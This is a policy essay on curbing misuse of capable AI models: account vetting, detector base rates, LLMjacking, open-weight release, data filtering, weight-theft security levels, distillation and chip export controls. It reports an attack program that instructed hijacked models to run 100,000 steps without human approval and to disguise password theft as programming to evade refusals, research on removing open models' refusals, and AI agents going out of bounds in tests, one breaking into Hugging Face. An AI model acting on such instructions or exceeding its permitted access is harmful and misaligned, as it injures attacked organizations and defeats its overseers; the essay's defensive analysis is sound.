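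A vetted customer may also lose control of the agent, which identity checks do not prevent. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Cyber, tested without the safety instructions that customers' versions get, went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. At the lower rate, a security firm that carried out 10,000 such runs would still see about seven go out of bounds.

Anthropic also sells narrower access through Claude Security, which lets companies on its Enterprise plan scan their code with Mythos 5.2. They don't have to join the verification programme, but they receive only a list of flaws, not unrestricted use of the model. A person evading the rules could presumably submit someone else's public code, so the provider still needs to check whose code it is scanning.

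Some evidence suggests that vetted users do useful work. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* names NATO and the French, German and Polish cyber agencies among its customers. It also cites a review in which two EU bodies used models from OpenAI and others to examine 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95%. OpenAI chose these examples, and they show how much defenders gained. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the attacks that the tiers prevented.

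### Ten evaders in a million accounts

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and 10 of them belong to evaders. Its detector catches 90% of evaders and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 9 evaders and about 1,000 innocent customers (0.001 × 999,990), so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts will belong to evaders.

Reviewers then check the 1,009 alerts. If they uphold 95% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones, about 8.6 evaders and 10 innocent customers remain. If the provider banned all of them, slightly more than half of the bans would hit innocent customers.

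If each alert takes half an hour, the review takes about 505 hours, or a week's work for 13 people. Halving the detector's false alarms would halve the work and the wrongful bans, while raising its catch rate from 90% to 99% would find less than one more evader. For ordinary fraud, the provider should therefore reduce false alarms first. If the missed evader might be planning a mass killing, catching them may justify many more hours spent on false alarms, so the detector should be more sensitive for biological weapons than for spam.

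A second review takes little work because only about 19 cases are left. If the second reviewers were as accurate as the first and their mistakes were independent, about 8.1 evaders and 0.1 innocent customers would remain. But two people who read the same records will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second reviewer needs new information, such as the customer's explanation. Asking for an explanation warns an evader, so when an attack seems to be under way, the provider should suspend the account first and ask afterwards.

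The provider has also read the records of about 111 innocent people for every evader it flagged, and those records may contain medical questions or trade secrets. It can reduce the intrusion by showing reviewers only the flagged passages at first and by logging who opens the rest.

Tiers can improve these odds. If all 10 evaders were among 10,000 accounts that do security work, the same detector would flag 9 evaders and about 10 innocent customers, so nearly half of the alerts would be true. But honest testers write the same kind of exploits as criminals, so the false-alarm rate among them might be 5%, which would mean 500 false alerts. Evidence that a customer has permission to test a particular system would distinguish honest testers from criminals far better than the content of their requests.

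The invented numbers are plausible. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a honeypot, a decoy system that records attacks, that ran for about three months. It collected 8,130,731 hacking attempts, of which 8 were identified as possible AI agents, about one in a million. A test that wrongly flagged 0.1% of those attempts would have raised more than 8,000 false alarms. AI agents are surely more common among attackers now, but the customers a provider most wants to find are still very rare.

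### Stolen access

All of this assumes that the account belongs to the person using it. On 21 October 2026 the security company Symantec described attackers who avoid opening an account by taking over somebody else's model access, known as LLMjacking. Symantec had set up a honeypot that looked like an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the operators of an attack program sent the honeypot their complete instructions during the summer, expecting a real model to carry them out.

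The instructions told the model to work for up to 100,000 steps without human approval, looking for targets, stealing databases and passwords, and installing cryptocurrency-mining software. They also disguised password theft as ordinary programming work to get past a commercial model's refusals. The program included tools for finding more exposed models and leaked access keys, which could then be used to run further thefts.

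The evidence is stronger for what the operators wanted than for what they achieved. The honeypot did not run the attackers' tools (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). It logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most came from people or programs looking for open models or trying stolen keys. Symantec did not say how many attackers were behind the requests or how many victims the program had compromised (TechRadar, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*).

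An identity check doesn't stop someone using stolen access, because the provider has checked the account's owner, who may be a respectable company. Banning the account then locks out the victim, while the thief moves on to another key. The account's clean history also makes the first suspicious requests easier to overlook. If the stolen key is for a hosted model, the provider's refusals and screening still apply, and a sudden change in the account's hours, location or spending may reveal the theft. If the thief has taken over a company's private server running an open-weight model, no provider is monitoring its use.

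Bans and country restrictions also create customers for the thieves. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) found that some attackers sold stolen access to people whom providers had banned and to buyers in sanctioned countries. The security company Truesec expects American attempts to keep the latest models from countries such as China to increase the thefts, which seems likely given these earlier sales.

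### What owners of exposed systems should have to do

The owner of an exposed system is often better placed than the provider to stop the theft. The systems that Symantec's attackers looked for included private model servers left open by default, gateways through which a company's staff share its paid accounts, and hastily built test systems. A regulator could require organizations that run them to do the following:

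- Require a login on every model server, gateway and connected tool, and keep it off the public internet unless outsiders need it.
- Give each access key only the permissions it needs, with a spending limit and an expiry date.
- Accept requests only from approved networks where the model is dangerous enough to justify the trouble.
- Keep logs, cancel stolen keys at once, and tell the provider within a fixed time.

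None of this requires new technology, and governments already impose similar duties on themselves. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) cites a June 2026 order from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that cut the time allowed to fix the highest-risk flaws to three days. The order applies to federal agencies, which are easier to command than start-ups that lose track of their test servers.

The number of owners is the main difficulty. In January 2026 two security companies found 175,000 publicly exposed servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for using AI models on one's own computer, according to F5's *AI capabilities are advancing faster than AI security*. No regulator could inspect them all. Requiring the makers of such software to ship it closed to the internet by default would be more practical, because an owner would then have to choose to expose it. The EU's Cyber Resilience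 Act will require secure design from December 2027, but its exemption for non-commercial open-source software may cover some of the free tools that people use to run models.

Owners already have a financial motive to secure their accounts, since they may have to pay for what a thief uses. Business Standard (2026) describes a case in August in which an attacker used a stolen cloud identity to run several models, though the final bill is unknown. But the bill doesn't include the harm to people the thief uses the models to attack, so owners still need a legal duty to do so. The law could cap the bill for owners who have taken the required steps, which would protect small firms without rewarding carelessness.

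### Identity checks and the people they exclude

Because of these checks, providers turn away or monitor many honest people. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that security researchers complained of frequent refusals through the summer. Some still say that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). They have a point when the open model is good enough for the attack, because refusing defenders something that any criminal can download protects nobody. Providers should therefore regularly compare each restriction with what open models can do.

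Vetting favours established organizations over independent researchers and small firms. An individual can't apply for Daybreak Red, and a two-person security company may struggle to prove its record. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for those who protect essential services, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits for open-source security. Money helps a water company that already qualifies more than it helps a talented amateur without an employer. The amateur would be better served by a way to apply through a university or professional body that could vouch for the work.

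If a provider stores a dissident's passport scan with a month of their conversations, a hostile government may try to steal or demand the file, which is a worse danger to the dissident than being refused service. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* links Anthropic's 30-day retention period to possible access by the US government, because a White House order contains a period of the same length. The link is weak, because the order is about sharing new models with the government, not customers' conversations. Still, a rule that requires providers to keep records should also state who may see them and when the provider must delete them.

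Most of the conflict disappears if providers ask for identity only when a customer wants a dangerous ability. Someone writing a pamphlet against a government doesn't need to develop exploits and should be able to stay anonymous. A journalist who suspects spyware on her phone is a harder case, because analysing malware is one of the tasks Daybreak Blue covers. An independent body could check her identity and tell the provider only that she passed, so that her name and her questions are never stored together. The provider could still ban her account, and a court could order the body to name her if she turned out to be evading the rules. She would have to trust the court, which she could not do if it answered to the government spying on her.

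## Models that are downloaded, copied or stolen

Account checks, filters and bans depend on the model staying on the provider's computers. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without the provider. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026), a developer that publishes weights permanently gives up the ability to watch for misuse, repair the safeguards, choose its users or withdraw the model. A court could order the developer to take the file off its website, but that would not remove copies already on private machines.

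A copy of a model keeps its trained refusals, but anyone who has the weights can weaken them with further training. Russell wanted every open copy to carry code that would let a regulator shut it down, which would work only if the holder could not remove the code.

Others can obtain a model's weights or abilities in three ways. The developer can publish the weights, a rival can copy some of the abilities by distillation, and a thief can steal the weights file. A regulator can most easily attach conditions to publication, because the developer chooses when to publish.

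### Do safeguards survive in an open model?

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 21 open-weight models kept refusing harmful requests after being deliberately altered. Five of the models had extra defences against alteration. The researchers tried nine kinds of alteration and counted an altered model only if it kept at least 90% of its original score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 is a full and convincing answer. All 21 models scored above 0.74 in their worst case.

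None of the five added defences held, though these models had at most 8 billion weights and a convincing answer to a harmful request is not always correct. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review of earlier defences, whose inventors often reported that they withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of further training. Outside testers found that the best lasted only several hundred steps. A regulator should therefore have someone other than the inventor test a defence.

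### Filtering the training data

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that an evader has no suppressed ability to restore. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents related to biological threats. One program flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and in some versions a second program decided which of those to drop. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

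The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subjects and no worse on unrelated ones. The researchers then trained the models on text about those subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The models still substantially resisted relearning the subjects, and their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models with earlier defences.

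O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run more. They think good training text may be harder to get. The relatively harmless biology collection they used cost its makers more than $200,000, including its tests. That expense might stop a small terrorist cell, but a state laboratory would already have the text and the experts.

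Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information, for example by connecting the model to a search tool. The model can then use what it reads, although the user still has to find a source that contains it.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing compute by a factor of only about 30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

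The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger. But the experiment covered only small models and a harmless subject, so a developer would have to check whether the trend continues.

Filtering training data probably works better against biological weapons than against hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to produce abuse. Much of hacking is ordinary programming, so a model trained on data thoroughly filtered to remove hacking skills would probably be bad at programming.

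### Testing, staging and a ceiling

Once the model is trained, the developer should have an outside team weaken its refusals, as a determined user could, and then measure what the altered model can do, since evaders will have that version. Some models hardly need altering. AISI found that safeguards barely interfered with its hacking tests of two leading Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, later helped British and American government testers develop exploits and carry out attacks without refusing.

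Releasing a model in stages lets the developer stop if it finds a serious problem. It can offer the model through accounts first, then give the weights to a few outside researchers, and finally publish them. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger versions over about nine months. The middle stage is risky because any of the researchers can leak the weights. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly.

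Government testing has to fit into these stages. In July 2026 AISI said it would run its hacking tests on Kimi K3 once Moonshot had published the weights. Testing after publication is useful for warning defenders, but a regulator that wants the power to refuse a release needs the results beforehand.

The regulator also has to decide how capable a model can be before its weights must stay closed. One option is a fixed ceiling. For example, the model must not be able to complete a realistic attack on a company's network without human help, even after someone alters it. Another is to compare the model with what people can already download, and allow publication if it adds little. The comparison is fairer to the publisher, but as with the FDA's equivalence route for medical devices, each release becomes the baseline for the next, so the least careful publisher in the world sets the standard for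 the rest.

A regulator could use the comparison for ordinary models and a fixed ceiling for those that could help cause mass deaths. American policy does neither yet. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed frontier models for cyber risk, but it leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

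### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without anyone publishing or stealing the model. A company sends a hosted model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers do this lawfully with their own models to make cheaper versions. It becomes evasion when a rival does it against the provider's terms, usually through accounts that hide who is asking. The copy lacks the filters around the original, and it refuses harmful requests only if the new developer trains it to.

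In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models.

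DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in a 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 model. It said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train the underlying model might contain text those models had written. That answer predates the 2026 accusations and does not address the accounts Anthropic described. Critics also pointed out that the American companies had trained their own models on other people's writing without asking.

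The provider holds most of the evidence, so outsiders can't easily check either side. Test results give only indirect clues. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks but failed at the hardest levels of exploit development and trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A model trained mainly on another model's answers might well do worse on problems unlike those it had seen. But a model whose developer had less compute might also do worse, so the result does not prove copying.

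A provider has to look for distillation across accounts because each account's use can look normal. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The provider can also cap the volume for new customers and withhold the model's detailed reasoning, which is especially useful for training, but it can't withhold the answers customers pay for. These measures can make copying slower and more expensive, but a patient rival with enough accounts will still collect some answers to train on.

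### Theft and RAND's five security levels

A thief who takes the weights gets the whole model, possibly including a version the developer considers too dangerous to sell. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare protecting weights with guarding other secrets that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. They are mainly concerned here about rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

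RAND, an American research organization, published a scale in 2024 for judging how well developers protect their models from theft. Each security level (SL) describes the strongest attacker a developer should usually be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker making an opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
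| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A regulator can use the scale to match protection to danger. SL2 may be enough for a model whose theft would mainly hurt its owner's profits. A model that could help a gang attack hospitals needs at least SL3, and one that a hostile government would badly want needs SL4 or SL5. SL3 might not be enough even against a poor state. The FBI accused North Korea of stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, which would pay for 150 operations at the top of the SL4 budget.

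To reach the higher security levels, a developer keeps fewer copies of the weights, lets fewer people near them, requires two people to approve any transfer, encrypts the weights even while chips are using them, and hires outsiders to try to steal them. These measures slow research, and Hendrycks and colleagues list the balance between security and productivity among the problems that have no purely technical solution. RAND thought SL5 would take years to reach and require help from national security agencies.

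Limiting how fast data can leave a developer's systems is a cheap and useful defence against theft, because a model's weights make a very large file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a million megabytes. If the developer limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy the model, which gives the developer time to notice. In July OpenAI took about that long to spot suspicious activity after agents in its hacking tests first reached the internet. This is a reason to doubt that a developer would notice a theft in time, although the test systems may have had weaker monitoring than the systems where OpenAI keeps its weights.

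There is little public evidence of the security levels developers have reached, and it comes mostly from the developers themselves. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the measures were meant to stop most attackers, including organized criminals, but not the most sophisticated states. If that is accurate, it would be roughly SL3. Known leaks also show weaknesses among partners. In 2024 the French company Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of its models. A regulator should therefore require an independent test at the level the developer claims, covering every partner that holds a copy. The regulator should keep the detailed results secret, because a list of weaknesses would help a thief.

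### How long a closed model stays ahead

Even if no developer publishes a dangerous model and nobody steals one, other companies will build models with similar abilities, more cheaply as training costs fall, and some will publish the weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has estimated how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier, or six months under a stricter rule that required the open model's estimated score to be higher.

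Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. And the leading laboratories do not always release their best models.

AISI compared the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with that of older closed models, using 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. In the simulation it reports in most detail, an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate from October, based on an index of hacking ability.

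| Measure | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall ability | Best available each day | 4 months on average, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
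| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Overall, AISI finds a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They also had no active defenders, so they show how the models compare rather than how an attack on a well-guarded company would go.

A planner should use the short end of the range, because preparing too early costs less than preparing too late. If a closed model first shows a dangerous ability on 1 January, everyone should plan as if evaders will be able to download it by 1 May. The months might go as follows:

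1. In January the developer tells the regulator, which has the best open models tested in altered form to see how far behind they are.
2. By the end of February, defenders have used the closed model to look for flaws in the most widely used software.
3. By the end of March, the software makers have shipped repairs, and the regulator has decided whether the next open models would cross its ceiling.
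4. In April, hospitals, banks and utilities install the repairs and disconnect what they can't repair.

The last step is likely to run late. An organization that takes five months to install a repair would be exposed from 1 May until the end of May, even if the repair had been ready on the first day. Repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. It did this for six releases, after the fixes were public but before users had received the update. Software makers therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

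The lag is an average over past models and may not hold for the next ones. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If the lag of four to seven months holds, open models would match them between August and November 2026. AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether this will happen.

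### Delay or prevention

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models have caught up with closed ones, so it is too late to reserve powerful hacking tools for well-meaning users. He agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which had told organizations to get ready.

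CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it was released but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. "Closed the gap" therefore goes too far. But Uren is right about prevention, because a rule that keeps one country's best models closed cannot stop evaders from eventually getting the same abilities elsewhere.

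The delay still has some value if defenders use it. It recurs with each new model, so evaders who depend on open weights stay some months behind defenders who have access to closed models. How much this helps depends on the harm. Software makers can repair a flaw within four months, but nobody can develop, test and distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen that fast. Limits on models that help with biological weapons therefore need the support of many countries, whereas one country's limits on hacking models can do some good alone.

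### The case for open weights

Defenders of open weights argue that the harm from closing models would outweigh the benefit of these few months. Outside researchers can study an open model's internal workings as well as its answers. AISI needs weights for some of its safety research, and O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could check and extend the work. If only the developers had weights, the public would have to rely on those developers to find and admit faults.

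Open models also compete with the large providers. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run of its network simulation cost about $85 on Anthropic's models, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. The low prices benefit schools and small companies as well as criminals. A customer with its own copy does not have to worry that the provider will change or withdraw the model.

Open models are also more private, because a model running on the user's own computer sends nothing to a provider. A journalist who suspects spyware on her phone could use one to examine the phone without an identity check.

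The strongest argument for open models is that defenders need them. The Next Web reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. ORF Middle East, a think tank, points out that only a few hundred approved organizations can use the most capable American hacking models, and that nobody choosing those organizations can know who will be attacked next. It thinks most governments and companies may have no realistic choice in the near term but to build their defences on open models.

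Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, told The Next Web that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He is probably right about hospitals, which often run old equipment that is hard to update. But he would keep dangerous capabilities out of open models, and the model that helped Hugging Face was probably the most capable open hacking model of its time. A limit on open models' capabilities strict enough to keep that model from criminals would also have kept it from Hugging Face, which would then have needed prior approval to use a closed model.

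Scrutiny, competition and privacy mostly don't require the most dangerous models. A school doesn't need a model that can take over a company's network, and researchers can learn a good deal from weaker ones. A high ceiling on the capabilities of open models would therefore do little harm to these purposes. For defence, though, governments that want a ceiling would have to greatly widen access to closed models, including for organizations abroad.

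Restrictions on publishing dangerous weights would also have to account for publishers in other countries. ORF Middle East argues that American restrictions have shifted the most advanced open releases to Chinese laboratories without reducing attacks. If only the United States banned publication, American evaders could download Chinese weights, and American companies would lose customers to the laboratories that published them. The ban would delay evaders only while the best foreign open models remained less capable than the American models it kept closed.

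## Controlling chips and computing power

Nobody can recall model weights once people have copied them. But a copy is useless without chips to run it on, and training a model that rivals the best takes many thousands of chips. Chips are hard to make and fairly easy to count, so governments have tried to control who gets them.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's chips. Chipmakers buy their machines from a few suppliers, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. A government with influence over these companies can affect most of the world's supply of AI chips. Chips can also be tracked, because each one has a serial number, travels by ship or plane, and can be in only one place at a time.

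Large numbers of chips also use enough electricity to be noticed. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts. Cooling and other equipment roughly double that, to about as much as 100,000 American homes use. The power company will know about a site that size, and treaty inspectors could too. But a server with eight of these chips draws only about 10 kilowatts, so electricity use will not reveal a gang running a downloaded model on one.

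### From defining the chip to inspecting the buyer

The regulator first needs to define restricted chips in a way that designers can't easily get around. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips. Nvidia then made versions for China with slower links and much the same computing power. A year later BIS dropped link speed from the definition, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). It added a limit on performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area, to stop buyers from using a larger number of smaller chips instead.

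BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The main threshold in the 2023 rule was 4,800.

Before this November, exporters needed a licence to send restricted chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply a company anywhere in the world if its headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

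A licence requirement limits chip exports only to the extent that officials refuse licences. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a stronger version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Tencent received approval for 150,000 of them and Alibaba for 75,000, although the Pentagon now lists both companies as linked to China's military. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

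Chinese companies also commented on the conditions for these sales. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) cites a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. The Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions, and Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance. Regulators often consult industry, but the conditions were meant to restrain these two customers. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of their edits.

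The seller also has to find out who owns the buyer and whom the buyer serves. Smugglers can set up a new company quickly, so a buyer's absence from a blacklist proves little. The seller learns more by checking whether the buyer has a building, a power contract and paying customers to match its order. For example, 10,000 H100s would need about 14 megawatts by the figures above.

Somebody has to visit the site to catch resale. Suppose a buyer has resold 1,000 of its 10,000 chips. An inspector who picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips would miss the resale only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). If the buyer had resold 100, the inspector would miss it about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). A short visit can therefore catch large-scale resale but would probably miss small-scale resale. The inspector has to choose the serial numbers, because the buyer would choose chips it still had.

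### How many chips reach China illegally

Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Anyone making such an estimate has to work from the deals that are discovered.

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months, which provides a rough cross-check. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 33,000 chips, or 130,000 a year at that rate. Smugglers charge more than the normal price, so $1 billion may have bought fewer.

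Prosecutors have dealt with much smaller quantities. The American Bazaar mentions US criminal cases over more than $160 million of Nvidia chips, which is about 5,000 chips at the same price. Ten times that number would still be less than half of the central estimate for 2024. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in one of the cases.

The lawful approvals were larger than either, covering about six times as many chips as the central smuggling estimate. A decision to license sales could therefore strengthen a rival more than a year of smuggling would.

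### Megaspeed

The largest publicly known case of suspected chip diversion involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. It began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business and became the biggest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures reported in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. Nobody has said publicly how much of this hardware, if any, went on to China.

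US authorities opened an investigation in 2024. According to a joint government statement cited in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department handed the case to the Justice Department late that year, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted the investigators. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Teter said a senior Commerce official gave him permission to talk to the investigators, who told him that discussing an open case would be "highly unusual."

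In October 2026 the Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China calls the accusation groundless. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. Organizations on the list need a licence to receive American goods, and the department normally refuses to grant one.

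One of the six was Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, which had lent Megaspeed money through a Malaysian company, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has found any.

Experts disagree about how much the listing will restrict Megaspeed. The department did not apply the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Chris McGuire, a former White House export-control official, argues that without it the listing will barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips, because they are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate rule already covers the most advanced chips wherever they are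 made. That seems right, so the likely gap is in access to weaker chips.

Roughly two years passed between the first investigation and the listing. The department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the department also held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT. A list of names can't stay current when companies form faster than officials investigate them. Nvidia acted at least 17 months before the government did, so a regulator could reasonably require chipmakers to report a customer as soon as they stop selling to it.

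### Renting instead of buying

Under the 2023 rule, Chinese developers could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The rule barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly mention data centres in countries such as Malaysia that bought chips and rented them to Chinese companies. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of it to Chinese companies.

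BIS addressed this in an interim rule that it released on 16 November 2026 and that took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main requirements:

- Exporters need a licence if they know that restricted chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies from the embargoed countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centres that share computing work count as one.
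- The rule also covers chips already in place. An operator that later starts renting them out in this way needs permission, and one that was already doing so has 90 days to get a licence, which runs to 17 February 2027.
- Exporters have to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre can't or won't explain, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping.
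- Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whatever their use. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports on what they ship.

*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) repeats a TechCrunch calculation that twelve million TPP is about 750 H100 or H200 chips. That is too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but plenty to run one. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits in the memory of eight H200s, so 750 could run more than 90 copies at once. The rule therefore limits training much more than it limits the use of agents for hacking. It also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social networks, and somebody will have to check that the chips are used only for that.

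BIS also claims that the 2023 rule banned this kind of rental all along. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the claim, with some justification. In May 2025, BIS described supplying chips to cloud companies for training Chinese models as a red flag for possible military use (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). An agency would hardly call something a warning sign if it thought it was already illegal. Companies that followed the earlier guidance may now face penalties, and they will be less inclined to trust the next guidance.

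### Finding a chip by signal delay

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool estimates where its chips are. It was optional for customers when it began in 2025, which limited its use against smugglers, as Tom's Hardware pointed out at the time. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialize in AI to install it. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalty for refusing.

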